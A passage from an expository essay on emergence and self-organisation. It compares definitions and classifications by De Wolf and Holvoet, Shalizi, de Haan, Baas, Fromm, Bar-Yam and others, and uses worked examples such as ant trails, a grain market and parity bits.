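A better example would not depend on plans or leaders. Suppose that a hundred weights swing from separate strings, too far apart to disturb one another. Friction brings each to rest, so the whole moves from a great many possible states to a single one without outside control. Every part has the property of being at rest, so nothing is emergent. If self-organisation is a fall in entropy, as it is for von Foerster, the weights self-organise without emergence. If self-organisation is a rise in statistical complexity, they do not self-organise, because a motionless system leaves nothing to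 predict. Most people would probably say that the weights have just stopped moving.

De Wolf and Holvoet's claim is therefore better supported for emergence without self-organisation, which is common (any car is an example), than for self-organisation without emergence. The latter seems to require either a strict definition of emergence or a broad definition of self-organisation. When parts with no leader and no plan become ordered relative to one another, the resulting pattern is emergent on the simple view, because no part has it by itself.

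De Wolf and Holvoet's requirement of decentralised control also brings emergence closer to self-organisation than they may have intended. Self-organisation in the strong sense excludes controllers inside the system as well as outside it, so it already requires decentralised control, and the two concepts then share one of their main conditions. Dropping this condition from the definition of emergence keeps the concepts further apart, and means the circle can count as emergent whether or not a leader arranged it.

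Here are the four combinations, with an example of each. Every cell names a property as well as a system, because the same system can have both emergent and non-emergent properties:

| | The system organises itself | The system does not organise itself |
|---|---|---|
| **The property is emergent** | Ants settle on one of two equal branches. The property is the trail. | A gas has long been at rest in a closed box. The property is its pressure. |
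| **The property is not emergent** | Robots that share a drawing move into a circle. The property is the circle, which De Wolf and Holvoet would not count as emergent. | Someone tips bricks into a heap. The property is the total mass. |

Anyone who doubts that an ideal gas has emergent properties can replace it with a car and its maximum speed as the example in the upper right cell. There is no equally safe replacement for the robots.

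### Cause or effect

De Wolf and Holvoet note that most systems in the literature show both emergence and self-organisation, and they recommend that engineers combine the two. The designer of a large network of agents needs to keep each agent simple, so no agent can hold a plan of the whole. The network is also too complex for the designer to impose a structure in advance. The structure therefore has to form from the agents' interactions.

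They think nonlinearity, meaning that a small cause can have a large effect, belongs more specifically to the combination of emergence and self-organisation, although it is often ascribed to one or the other. Positive feedback enlarges a slight difference until it has used up the available resources, and negative feedback allows the system to leave that arrangement when circumstances change. The ants on the forked bridge fit this description.

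Researchers disagree about how emergence and self-organisation are linked when they occur together. Some regard self-organisation as the cause. They identify it with the micro-level interactions between the parts, which produce the emergent property. Others regard self-organisation as the effect. De Wolf and Holvoet cite the computer scientists Van Parunak and Sven Brueckner, who place self-organising behaviour at the macro level. The parts of such a system usually move in complicated and disordered ways, so an increase in order can appear only in the behaviour of the whole.

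The ants illustrate both views. Early on, an ant is about equally likely to take either branch, which gives an entropy of 1 bit per choice. After 300 crossings of one branch and 100 of the other, the next ant has an 88 per cent chance of taking the busier branch, and the entropy has fallen to 0.53 bits. Meanwhile, the scent molecules spread through the air and their entropy rises. The traffic thus becomes more ordered as the molecules become less so, as Parunak and Brueckner's view would suggest. But the traffic became orderly because ants laid scent and other ants followed it, which is what the other side means by a cause.

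Much of this dispute is about words, because "self-organisation" can refer either to the interactions between parts or to the growing order. Interactions between ants come before the trail and produce it, so self-organisation with the first meaning causes an emergent result. With the second meaning, self-organisation is itself emergent in the simple sense, because the colony becomes more orderly and no single ant does. The dispute becomes substantial only if someone turns either view into a general rule. A car's maximum speed is a counterexample to the rule that every emergent property results from self-organisation, since it is emergent but the car does not organise itself. The rule that all self-organisation is an emergent effect conflicts with De Wolf and Holvoet's example of agents that organise themselves by a shared plan, without emergence.

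### Why one raises complexity and the other lowers it

De Wolf and Holvoet support the second view by quoting Shalizi's remark that self-organisation increases statistical complexity while emergence, "generally speaking, reduces it". This looks like a contradiction if the same system can show both.

The two halves of the remark are consistent because they concern different comparisons. *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, Shalizi's doctoral thesis and the source of the remark, defines self-organisation as a self-generated increase in statistical complexity, which compares one description of a system at two times. To identify emergence, Shalizi compares two descriptions of the system over the same period and asks whether the coarser one predicts more efficiently. A coarser description usually needs less memory. For a cubic centimetre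 of argon, the memory needed falls from 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits to 33.3. A system can therefore become more complex over time at every level while the macro level remains simpler than the micro level throughout.

The qualification "generally speaking" is needed because a coarse description sometimes requires more memory than a fine one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second and we describe the system by the last two tosses. Only the latest toss helps to predict the next description, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit. Now suppose we record only whether the last two tosses were tails followed by heads. Just after such a pair, the next toss cannot complete another. On the following tosses the chance is 1/4, then 1/3, then 3/8, rising towards 1/2 until another pair appears. Because this coarser description does not always show the latest toss, the best prediction requires a count of the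 tosses since the last pair, and the complexity is about 2.7 bits.

*Emergence in artificial life* (2021) goes further than Shalizi and suggests that emergence and self-organisation are "better understood as opposites". It equates emergence with the production of information, which it likens to entropy and disorder, and self-organisation with the reduction of entropy. If *E* here stands for emergence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* for self-organisation, then

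*S* = 1 − *E*.

With *E* = *H*/*H*max, *S* is simply von Foerster's redundancy *R*.

On this measure, emergence and self-organisation can trivially occur apart, because each is greatest when the other is absent. No system can lack both. A series of fair coin tosses has maximum emergence, although the series as a whole has no pattern that the single tosses lack. Emergence in this sense is a different concept from what Shalizi or De Wolf and Holvoet mean by the word. The article warns that the measure cannot determine whether a system is self-organising and can only compare degrees of organisation in a given context. It adds that a system can show more self-organisation at one scale and more emergence at another.

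### Halley and Winkler's classification

Julianne Halley and David Winkler's *Classification of emergence and its relation to self-organization* (2008) describes and classifies emergence in terms of self-organisation, rather than asking whether the two are the same. It uses this classification to explain how thermodynamic equilibrium, nonlinearity and computability relate to emergence. This approach is more promising than Goldstein's definition because a classification can include emergence in systems that do not organise themselves.

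Equilibrium is the most useful of the three concepts for separating the standard examples. The gas at rest is at equilibrium, and its emergent pressure persists without a supply of energy. Convection cells exist only while heat flows through the fluid. Goldstein's requirement that emergent systems be beyond equilibrium would by itself exclude the gas.

But the distinction between equilibrium and non-equilibrium doesn't exactly match the distinction between emergence alone and emergence with self-organisation. Shalizi points out that many phase transitions, such as the growth of crystals and the magnetisation of iron, look like self-organisation, yet the systems involved are or can be at thermodynamic equilibrium. In Heylighen's account of iron, the magnetic fields of a few neighbouring atoms happen to line up, their stronger joint field turns other atoms the same way, and the alignment spreads.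 This is positive feedback without a leader, much as with the ants. Once magnetised, a block of iron can stay that way without any flow of energy, so a person who looked only at the final state would group it with the gas.

How easily a macro property can be computed is little guide to whether the system organised itself. An engineer can calculate a car's maximum speed and a physicist can calculate when convection begins, but only convection is self-organised.

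### Testing for each separately

The cases suggest a procedure with two measurements, one along the axis of time and one along the axis of levels. It uses measures that Shalizi, Rosas and their colleagues developed for other purposes:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the boundary of the system, its micro states, the macro property in question and a measure of order.
2. Track order over time at a fixed level of description. If statistical complexity is the measure, calculate it early and late. Keep the inputs from outside constant or random, so that they cannot supply the structure. A rise under these conditions is evidence of self-organisation.
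3. Separately, compare macro with micro prediction over a period in which the system's behaviour is steady. Find out whether the macro description has a higher predictive efficiency than the micro description, or whether the macro property predicts its own future better than the single parts together do. A gain of either kind is evidence of emergence.
4. Combine the two answers.

Four systems give the four outcomes. In the second and third, the parts behave randomly until their own wiring brings about the change:

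| System | Complexity over time | Macro compared with micro | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon at equilibrium | Steady, at 33.3 bits for the macro description | Efficiency 0.87 against 0.5 | Emergence alone |
| Three switches that flip at random, and later tend to keep the number of "on" switches odd or even | Rises from about 0 to 1 bit | Odd or even now gives 0.53 bits about odd or even next, and single switches give none | Both |
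| Eight lamps in a ring that flicker at random, and later pass a single light round the ring | Rises from about 0 to 3 bits | No gain found | Self-organisation alone |
| Fair coin tosses | Steady at 0 | Nothing to predict at either level | Neither |

The ring of lamps fills the cell that was hardest to fill. Once the light is circulating, the present state of the lamps fixes the next one exactly, so the full description already has an efficiency of 1 and no coarse description can do better. The comparison with single parts is inconclusive. The position of the light carries 3 bits about its next position, while each lamp carries 0.54 bits. The total for all eight lamps is 4.35 bits, because they share much of their information and the sum counts it more than once. Yet no single lamp has the pattern of a light travelling round the ring. The ring shows self-organisation alone if emergence means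 a measurable gain in prediction, and both self-organisation and emergence if it means a property that the parts lack.

The second measurement can also give a false positive. Two coins lying untouched on a table pass the comparison with single parts, although they do not interact. One can check for this by separating the parts and repeating the measurement. The coins would give the same result in different rooms, whereas ants in separate jars would make no trail. This check rules out gains that do not come from interaction, but it would also rule out the pressure of a gas whose molecules never collided, so using it means adopting a stricter idea of emergence than the simple view.

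Comparing the levels both early and late shows whether the macro description became better over time or was better from the start. The procedure can therefore distinguish an event of emergence from an emergent property that was always there, two things that are not distinguished in De Wolf and Holvoet's gas example. The three switches show an event of emergence, because their total predicts nothing at first.

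The choices in the first step still affect the outcome. Gershenson and Heylighen showed that order can rise at one level of description while falling at another, so a result holds only for the level measured. The choice between entropy and complexity also matters, as in the example of the hundred weights coming to rest.

Self-organisation is harder to identify when a system's inputs have a structure of their own. Shalizi lists turbulence, ecosystems that regrow after a disturbance, and euphoria in financial markets as doubtful cases of self-organisation, and gives such cases as a reason for wanting a test. Physicists have long disagreed about whether the change from smooth to turbulent flow is self-organisation, but an experimenter can at least hold the inflow constant and measure whether complexity rises. Nobody can hold the news constant for a stock market, so a rise in complexity there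 might come from the traders' influence on one another or from events they all read about, and the first measurement alone would not show which.

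## Whether emergence depends on an observer: discovery, mechanistic and reflective emergence

Anyone who tests a system for emergence or self-organisation has to choose what to measure. J. de Haan classifies emergence by whether this observer is outside the system or part of it. Someone measuring a gas is outside it, and the molecules move the same way whether or not anyone reads the pressure gauge. In a market, the traders themselves read the price and use it to decide their next orders.

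### De Haan's three types

Scientists use the word "emergence" for very different phenomena, and de Haan (2006), in *How emergence arises*, asks what these have in common. The aim is a framework that leaves out the underlying mechanisms, so that a biologist and a sociologist can compare their cases. De Haan builds it from a new concept, the conjugate, and from a fresh look at where the observer stands relative to the system. Later accounts of the classification present its three types without using the conjugate. Gignoux and colleagues distinguish them by the observer's position and by what the property does:

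| Type | Where the observer stands | Effect of the property on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Outside | None |
| Mechanistic emergence | Makes no difference | Real consequences, observed or not |
| Reflective emergence | Inside, as part of the system | The observer may change how the system develops |

On this account, reflective emergence requires only one part to be an observer. A market qualifies if one trader watches the price and places orders large enough to affect it.

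Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, use a pattern that fits the description of a discovery, though they use it for another purpose. The successive rows of some cellular automata, printed one under another, form triangles made of smaller triangles. This happens, for example, when the first row has a single 1 and each cell then becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. The triangles appear only to someone who keeps a record of earlier rows. They make no difference to the cells, because each cell's next state depends on its neighbours' present states.

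The flow in a heated fluid layer is a case of mechanistic emergence because it affects the fluid by limiting its own strength, whether or not anyone observes it. This effect doesn't need the independent causal powers that Kim argued against, since the moving fluid carries the heat.

De Haan applies the classification to social systems, evolution and co-evolution in ecosystems. Societies contain observers, but ecosystems are harder to classify. A fox that eats more rabbits when rabbits are common is in effect responding to the size of the rabbit population, though it may be responding only to the rabbits it meets. Whether this is reflective or mechanistic emergence depends on what an animal must do to count as an observer.

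Cisneros reads the classification as a ranking by "strength", with fractals at the bottom and human societies and ecosystems at the top. (A fractal is a shape whose small pieces resemble the whole, like the nested triangles.) De Haan's abstract contains no such ranking. De Haan promises there to compare emergence in different types of system "on equal terms", but that applies to the systems and doesn't rule out ranking the types of emergence. Gignoux and colleagues also describe the classification without ranking the types.

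The definitions support a limited ordering. If an observer inside the system responds to a property, the property has consequences, so a reflective case meets the main condition for a mechanistic one and adds the requirement of such an observer. But it is hard to see why this should make the emergence stronger. The ordering would rank two farmers checking a price chalked on a board, as a reflective case, above a hurricane, which would be only mechanistic.

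### A market under all three types

A pattern in past prices can be a mere discovery, but the market price itself can't, because it determines who gets the goods. In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot reported that daily and monthly changes in cotton prices have distributions of nearly the same shape, after adjusting for their different sizes. Some of his records came from the nineteenth century, when merchants didn't know about this pattern and so couldn't act on it. A single large jump in the price could ruin a merchant, but the resemblance between the two distributions had no effect beyond that of the jumps themselves.

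Some invented numbers show how the other two types differ. Farmers sell their grain once a year. In a normal year each sack of seed yields ten sacks of grain, and the buyers' orders settle at a price of

*p* = 15 − *h*/20

coins a sack, where *h* is the harvest in sacks. Ten sacks of seed therefore give a harvest of 100 and a price of 10. One year a drought cuts the harvest to 50, and the price rises to 12.50.

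Suppose the farmers together always spend 100 coins on seed at the market price and pay no attention to the price. After the drought they get only 8 sacks for their money, so the next harvest is 80 sacks and the next price is 11 coins. This is mechanistic emergence because the price changes how much the farmers plant, although none of them has noticed this effect.

The example becomes one of reflective emergence if the farmers watch the price and plant one sack of seed for each coin in it, because a high price makes grain look worth growing. After the drought they plant 12.5 sacks, the next harvest is 125, and the price falls to 8.75.

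| Price in coins | Farmers spend a fixed sum | Farmers follow the price |
|---|---|---|
| Drought year | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| One year later | 11.00 | 8.75 |
| Two years later | 10.45 | 10.63 |
| Three years later | 10.22 | 9.69 |

In the first market a high price leads to another fairly high price, and in the second it leads to a low one. The distinction between mechanistic and reflective emergence therefore matters for prediction, because someone who knew only that the price affects planting could not tell which way next year's price would move.

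The farmers may notice the zigzag. Suppose they then correctly predict next year's price and plant accordingly. The harvest is then ten times that price, so *p* = 15 − *p*/2, which gives *p* = 10, and the market is back to normal one year after the drought. The economist John Muth made a similar argument about farm prices in 1961. A pattern can therefore disappear because its parts have observed it, which can't happen to convection cells.

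The type can also change over time. The pattern Mandelbrot found in old cotton prices was an example of discovery. If traders today use it to decide how much risk to take, it has become part of a case of reflective emergence. The types therefore classify a property of a system during a certain period, and one market can provide examples of all three.

### What counts as an observer inside the system

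Crutchfield had drawn a similar distinction in 1994, and Gignoux and colleagues follow his use of the word "discovery". He contrasted patterns that matter only to an outside observer with "intrinsic" emergence, in which the system itself uses the pattern. His example was also a market, where investors decide what to buy based on prices that their decisions have jointly produced. The observer in this case is a part of the system that can process information about the pattern and take advantage of it.

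Intrinsic emergence requires that something in the system use the emergent pattern as information, while mechanistic emergence requires only that the pattern have an effect. The flow in the heated fluid changes the temperature around it, but nothing in the fluid uses the flow as information, so its emergence is mechanistic but not intrinsic. The farmers who follow the price show both intrinsic and reflective emergence, and the two concepts seem to cover much the same cases.

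Dessalles and colleagues argue that a society can affect its members either through their perception of what is going on around them or through the structure of their social environment. Either route can lead to what the sociologist Nigel Gilbert named "immergence", in which the social structure reshapes individual behaviour. The two grain markets fit this distinction well. Farmers who follow the price plant more because they have seen the price, while farmers with a fixed budget plant less because their environment gives them less seed.

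Neither distinction specifies how sophisticated an observer has to be. A minimal standard would count any part as an observer if its rule for acting uses the value of the macro property. The farmers with a fixed budget fail this standard, since they do the same thing at every price and only the result differs. A trading program that sells grain whenever the price passes 12 coins meets it, and so does a thermostat that responds to the temperature of a room.

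*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) uses a stricter formal definition, which requires an observer to have a theory already and be able to compute the system's future behaviour from it. In this account, the observer and the observed system also disturb each other. The farmers who forecast the price would qualify as observers, but the program with its single threshold would not.

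Goldspink and Kay, in *Social Emergence*, set the highest standard for agents. They call emergence "reflexive" if the agents are self-aware and capable of language, and "non-reflexive" if they are not self-aware. The term is easy to confuse with de Haan's "reflective", but a market run entirely by trading programs could be reflective in de Haan's sense, under the minimal standard for observing, and non-reflexive in theirs.

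Goldspink and Kay think the difference makes emergence in human societies fundamentally unlike emergence elsewhere in nature. Language lets people do things that the trading programs cannot. For example, farmers who have talked about the zigzag could agree to store grain in good years, and the price would then follow a new rule that nobody could have inferred from their earlier planting.

Goldspink and Kay, in *Agent Cognitive Capabilities and Orders of Social Emergence*, ask how the range of emergent structures changes as agents gain more sophisticated cognitive abilities. They note that researchers have hardly explored this, in theory or in practice. In the grain market, for example, farmers who ignore the price, follow it or forecast it produce three different price histories. This supports the claim that cognitive abilities affect what emerges. But a simple program could do all three,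 so the example does not show that self-awareness or language makes a difference in kind.

### Baas's definition

The mathematician Nils Baas makes observation part of the definition of emergence itself. As *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* presents it, the definition starts from a family of agents *S*, a set of interactions between them, Int, and a set of observation mechanisms, Obs. These mechanisms measure properties on which the interactions may depend. Over time the interactions produce a new structure,

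*S*² = *R*(*S*, Obs, Int),

which new observation mechanisms, Obs′, can then examine. A property *P* is emergent if and only if

*P* ∈ Obs′(*S*²) and *P* ∉ Obs′(*S*).

In words, an observer using the same means of observation finds *P* in the whole but not in the separate agents. If Obs′ consists of looking for a price at which buy and sell orders balance, the observer finds one in the grain market but not in a single farmer.

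The observation mechanisms may be inside or outside the family of agents, so the definition covers both the historian who studies old prices and the farmer who reads a notice board, but doesn't by itself distinguish them. It also shares a problem with the simple view of emergence, because if Obs′ is a weighing scale, the exact weight of a brick wall counts as emergent. The definition makes explicit which observations a judgement of emergence depends on, but doesn't make the test for emergence stricter. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* adds that the definition is hard to apply in fields that have no formal account of observations, interactions and properties. Most of Baas's own examples come from physics and mathematics.

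The more distinctive idea is that a system can produce its own observers. In *On Emergence and Explanation*, Baas and Emmeche (1997) propose a general description of structures built from other structures, which they call hyperstructures. The description includes the means of observation, so a system can generate new ways of being observed, and new observers can emerge in it. For example, a newspaper founded by someone in the grain market would be both a product of the market and an observer of it. If it printed the average price in every village, farmers could respond to a quantity that none of them could see before.

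### The surprise test

An observer's reaction can also serve as the test of emergence. Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed such a test in 1999 for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots. It has three conditions:

1. A designer specifies the parts and their local interactions in one language.
2. An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language.
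3. The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The rules of the Game of Life are stated only in terms of cells and neighbours, while people who watch it talk about gliders that travel and collide. The first people to see a glider could well have been surprised. Someone who has worked through its four steps on paper is no longer surprised, so for that person the glider fails the surprise test, although its cells behave the same way. The test therefore classifies a system together with an observer at a certain time. It is useful for recording how people react to a design, but it is a poor definition of a property of the design. Dessalles and colleagues make a similar point about Bedau's weak emergence. Researchers may first find a pattern by simulation and later find an ordinary explanation for it, and its emergence then becomes merely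 nominal.

*A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* reports an argument that surprise makes more sense for an observer inside the system. Such an observer has an internal model of the rest of the system, and surprise is the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Farmers who plant after the drought expecting the price to stay at 12.50 get 8.75 instead. Their surprise is 3.75 coins, and it affects how much they plant the next year. An outsider's surprise at the same price doesn't affect planting, and a description of the market alone wouldn't include it.

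Gignoux and colleagues make surprise measurable for outside observers too. An observer predicts a series of states, compares it with the actual series using some measure of error, and is surprised if the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The observer makes a discovery if a new description reduces the error. Suppose an economist expects the grain price to return to 10 right after the drought and stay there, and tolerates an average error of half a coin. If the farmers follow the price, the economist's next three predictions are off by 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31, or 0.73 on average. The economist is surprised, adds last year's price to the description, and finds that the new description predicts every later price exactly.

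After that, Gignoux and colleagues no longer count anything about the zigzag as emergent. They use "discovery" for an event that ends apparent emergence, whereas de Haan uses it for a type of emergence. The zigzag, for example, is a discovery for the economist in the first sense, but it is reflective in de Haan's classification because it comes from farmers who watch the price. Mandelbrot's pattern was still a discovery in de Haan's sense after Mandelbrot described it.

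Peter Cariani, whose account also appears in *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems*, distinguishes two ways an observer's model can fall short. In "combinatorial" emergence, the observer can repair the model with quantities already in use, as the economist did with past prices. In "creative" emergence, the observer needs to measure something new. If the farmers had begun to forecast, past prices would no longer have been enough, and the economist might have had to ask them what they expected.

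### Whether emergence is subjective

Emergence may seem to be a matter of opinion if it depends on an observer, and *Detection and emergence* (2011) comes close to accepting this. It describes emergence as the activation of a high-level detector in the observer, which makes the thing observed simpler to describe. On this account, levels of organisation come from the way an observer's perception works, and "emergence does not lie in the system itself".

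Such a detector can shorten the description of a glider. To describe a lone glider for 1,000 steps, an observer without the concept of a glider has to list its five live cells at every step, which takes 5,000 positions. An observer who recognises gliders can give the 20 positions of the first four steps and add that the sequence repeats, each time one cell further down and to the right.

The observer's detectors determine whether anyone notices the glider. But the short description is correct because the cells repeat their arrangement, and no detector could make it correct for an R pentomino. The observer therefore doesn't decide whether a short description exists in a given language. *Detection and emergence* seems right about who recognises a pattern but wrong to conclude that the system contributes nothing to the pattern's emergence.

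In Shalizi's account, emergence depends mainly on the system. A macro description with higher predictive efficiency than the micro description has it no matter who does the calculation. Cisneros summarises three theorems about causal states that support this claim. The model built from a process's causal states predicts the process as well as possible, it is the smallest model that does so, and any other model that is equally good and equally small is equivalent to it. In principle, then, two researchers who make the same measurements cannot end up with rival best models. In practice they may, since Cisneros notes that no general method exists for constructing the model.

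The theorems apply only after the researchers have chosen what to measure. Suppose the farmers follow the price and one observer records only whether it is above or below 10. After the drought, the price alternates between above and below, so this observer has an exact rule. Another observer records whether the price is above or below 11. A price of 10.63 leads to 9.69, which is also below 11, but a price of 7 would lead to 11.50. This observer has no exact rule, because "below 11" can be followed by either result. The first description predicts its own next value better, and the second observer could confirm this. But someone who has promised to buy grain at 11 coins may still have good reason to use the second.

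Emergence depends on the chosen description much as speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. As with Gershenson and Heylighen's swarm, the observer chooses the description but not what follows from it. Shalizi's claim is therefore correct if "any observer" means any observer who starts from the same measurements.

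Some researchers want to remove even this dependence. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* objects that most definitions rely on a qualitative judgement of novelty, which makes the term ambiguous, and proposes a mathematical definition instead. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* measures emergence by algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, but proves that such measures still depend on the observer's formal theory, so a pattern that is new relative to one theory can be derivable in another.

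Emergence stops depending on the observer in one special case, when the amount of emergent information grows without limit. Every formal theory that an observer could devise then eventually fails to predict the system, so all observers agree that it is emergent. This is called "asymptotically observer-independent" emergence. The result concerns discrete deterministic systems in the limit of unbounded growth, so it can't be used to judge a market after a few harvests. But it shows that observer-dependence and objectivity are compatible in a precise sense.

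Gignoux and colleagues instead look to causes for a kind of emergence that doesn't depend on the observer. Of the four families of emergence they define, only "ontological emergence" is supposed to meet this condition. It occurs when a system's network of causes contains loops, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Both grain markets contain such a loop, because the price affects planting, which affects the harvest and so the next price. These loops can keep a system stable or destroy it whether or not anyone observes it.

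This is a sensible place to look, but the test is very broad, since two stones attracting each other by gravity form a loop. The network also depends on the observer more than the name suggests. Gignoux and colleagues build it from the components someone has chosen to include, and treat one state as the cause of the next at the shortest interval the observer can resolve. If an economist counts the grain trade as a single component, the network has no separate farmers and buyers. Ryan has a stronger case for properties such as the one-sidedness of a Möbius strip, which remains when the observer's resolution improves and disappears only when someone cuts the strip.

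Reflective emergence differs because some of the observers are part of the system an outsider has to describe. Two economists could agree on every measurement of soil, seed and past prices and still be unable to predict the grain price after the drought, because it also depends on what the farmers expect. The next price is 8.75 if the farmers expect the price of 12.50 to last, and 10 if they expect 10. Their expectations are opinions, but it is a fact about the market that they hold them, and the economists can find this out by asking.

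## What makes one kind of emergence stronger than another

De Haan's three types give at most a partial ranking, though many writers speak of weaker and stronger emergence as if there were a single scale. Four other classifications rank their types, each by a different rule: how hard a property is to derive, the feedback that produces it, how much an observer has to examine to find it, and how the micro and macro descriptions fit together.

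### How hard the property is to derive

Bedau ranks nominal emergence lowest, weak emergence next and strong emergence highest. The roundness of a circle is nominally emergent, because a circle consists of points, which have no shape. Bedau concludes that a robust form of weak emergence is "all the emergence to which we are now entitled".

Bedau's ranking uses derivability to separate weak emergence from merely nominal emergence, but causal power to separate strong emergence from both. Suppose that nobody could deduce the experience of red from the state of a brain, and that the experience has no effects. It would not be weakly emergent, because no simulation of the neurons would yield it, or strongly emergent in Bedau's sense, because it has no causal powers. It would therefore be only nominally emergent, the lowest grade, although experience is Chalmers's one clear case of strong emergence.

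### Which feedback produces it

The computer scientist Jochen Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, a paper from 2005, sorts cases by who or what affects whom. The main division is whether the whole acts back on its parts:

| Type | Feedback | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | None; a designer gives each part a fixed role | The function of a clock, the meaning of a sentence |
| Ib | Only between one part and another | Pressure, an avalanche |
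| IIa | From the whole to its parts, negative | Flocks, ant trails, prices under supply and demand |
| IIb | From the whole to its parts, positive | Fads, market bubbles, the victory of VHS tapes |
| IIIa | Both positive and negative | Zebra stripes, real stock markets, gliders |
| IIIb | Many loops, with learning or evolution | Leaps in evolution after a catastrophe, scientific revolutions |
| IV | All of these, and feedback between different evolving systems | Life, culture |

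Zebra stripes show how the two kinds of feedback in Type IIIa work together. One substance, the activator, speeds up production of both itself and a second substance, the inhibitor, which spreads faster. Where the activator is plentiful, it builds up faster than the inhibitor can suppress it. A little farther away, the inhibitor arrives first and suppresses the activator, so bands or spots form at fairly regular distances. In a stock market, rising prices attract imitators, who push prices higher until shares become so expensive that buyers stay away.

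Fromm says the classes stay the same if we sort by predictability instead. Type I is then predictable, Type II predictable in principle but not in detail, Type III chaotic or unpredictable, and Type IV unpredictable even in principle. But the glider is in Type III, and the path of a lone glider is easy to predict. Clocks don't all fit their class either. They are in Type Ia, where no part's behaviour is supposed to depend on the state of another, but a pendulum clock keeps time through feedback between the pendulum, which releases the wheels one tooth at a time, and the wheels, which push the pendulum.

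Fromm also seems to misclassify the ants. Their trail on the forked bridge involved both positive and negative feedback, which makes it Type IIIa by Fromm's own rule. A colony that stays on the longer branch because it marked that branch first is rather like the buyers who chose VHS because other people already had it.

Fromm's argument for Type IV relies on counting possibilities, which is a poor measure of how hard it is to work out what a system will do. Physicists have estimated that the whole universe, used as a computer, could have processed roughly 10¹²⁰ bits of information since it began. A chain of 93 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has about 10¹²¹ possible sequences. Fromm infers that no law about atoms could determine what organisms do, and makes a similar argument about sentences and culture. But a Game of Life board of 20 by 20 cells also has more than 10¹²⁰ possible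 states, and a person can find its next state by applying the rules 400 times.

Fromm insists that strong emergence in this sense breaks no physical law. His small-scale model of it is a Turing machine built from patterns in the Game of Life, because the same machine could run on quite different hardware. This independence is real, but every step of the machine still follows from the rules for single cells, so Bedau could call its behaviour weakly emergent at most. In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, Fromm attributes every case of strong emergence to evolution, which would exclude this model because a programmer designed it.

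### How much of the system an observer has to examine

Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, distinguishes four types by how the parts relate to the whole and to its surroundings:

- **Type 0** compares the whole with its parts in isolation. A list of the atoms in an object does not give their positions, so it leaves out most of what the object can do.
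- **Type 1**, or weak emergence, compares a detailed description of the whole with a coarse one. The coarse description is like a photograph with fewer pixels, which anyone could make from the original.
- **Type 2** is a form of strong emergence. A rule restricts the whole, although no corresponding rule restricts any part.
- **Type 3** is also strong. The property depends on something outside the system, as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock.

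Type 2 properties belong to the set of states that a system can be in, not to any single state. Bar-Yam's example is a row of bits in which the number of 1s must be odd. Three bits have eight possible states, and this rule allows four of them: 100, 010, 001 and 111. The first bit is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the first two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The same is true of every other bit and pair. The rule can be detected only by recording all three bits, even though any two bits determine the third.

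Bar-Yam measures this with "multiscale variety". At scale 1 it is the information needed to describe the whole system, in bits, and at scale *k* it leaves out information that fewer than *k* parts carry. Three ways of linking three bits give different results:

| Rule for the three bits | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the bits are independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three are equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
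| The number of 1s is odd | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Each row adds up to 3, the number of bits. Under the odd-number rule, two bits of information fix the whole state, so the figure at scale 1 is 2. Any bit can be worked out from the others, so no information belongs to one bit alone, and the figure at scale 2 is also 2. The figure at scale 3 must then be −1 for the row to add up to 3. This negative figure marks a restriction that holds for all three bits together but not for any pair.

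The rule does show up when something disturbs the system. An outside influence can't flip just one of the 100 bits, because that would leave an even number of 1s, but it can flip two together. A person watching a single bit would see attempts to flip it sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, for no visible reason. The rule affects how a part responds, even though it leaves no trace in a record of that part's states.

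A fixed budget is similar. Suppose four departments must each gain or lose one unit of money, and the total cannot change. Two must gain and two must lose, so a department that wants more needs another to accept less. Unlike the odd-number rule, this rule can be partly detected by looking at two departments at a time, because if one gains, the chance that a given other department also gains is only one in three.

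Ryan's shared secret and the three coins of Rosas and colleagues are cases of the same kind. They are good evidence that a researcher can study every part, and every pair of parts, and still miss something true of the whole, but they don't show that the whole can't be explained. Computers use a parity bit to detect errors in stored data, and a circuit calculates it from the other bits. Anyone who includes the circuit in the system can deduce the rule from the parts and their interactions, so the emergence is no longer strong by Bar-Yam's definition.

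### How the two descriptions fit together

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, want a classification that does not depend on anyone's surprise. They treat a theory as a set of possible states with a rule for how the states change. A macro theory emerges from a micro theory if it passes Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for coarse-graining, at least approximately and under suitable conditions: discarding detail first and discarding it last must give the same result. The types differ in how the map from micro to macro states treats the parts:

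- **Type 0.** The micro theory has no natural division into parts. In quantum mechanics, a single wave function describes several particles and usually does not split into one function for each. Heavy particles with fairly definite positions nevertheless follow Newton's laws closely.
- **Type 1.** Each macro part consists of particular micro parts that are close together. In Type 1a, a short formula gives the macro state, as when astronomers replace the Earth by its centre of mass. In Type 1b, the map requires something close to a list of cases.
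- **Type 2.** The macro theory includes things that depend on parts scattered through the system, or effects that skip over the parts in between. Their examples include mental states and treaties between countries.
- **Type 3.** The macro theory has additional variables that the micro state does not determine.

Carroll and Parola use the glider as their example of Type 1b because they think its definition cannot be much shorter than an explicit list of cells. This seems wrong, because sixteen small patterns, four for each diagonal direction, cover every lone glider on a board of any size. That list is very short compared with the number of possible states of even a small board. They admit that the difference between short and long maps is one of degree, but the glider's map is near the short end.

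Type 3 is their version of strong emergence. They picture the next state of an electron as

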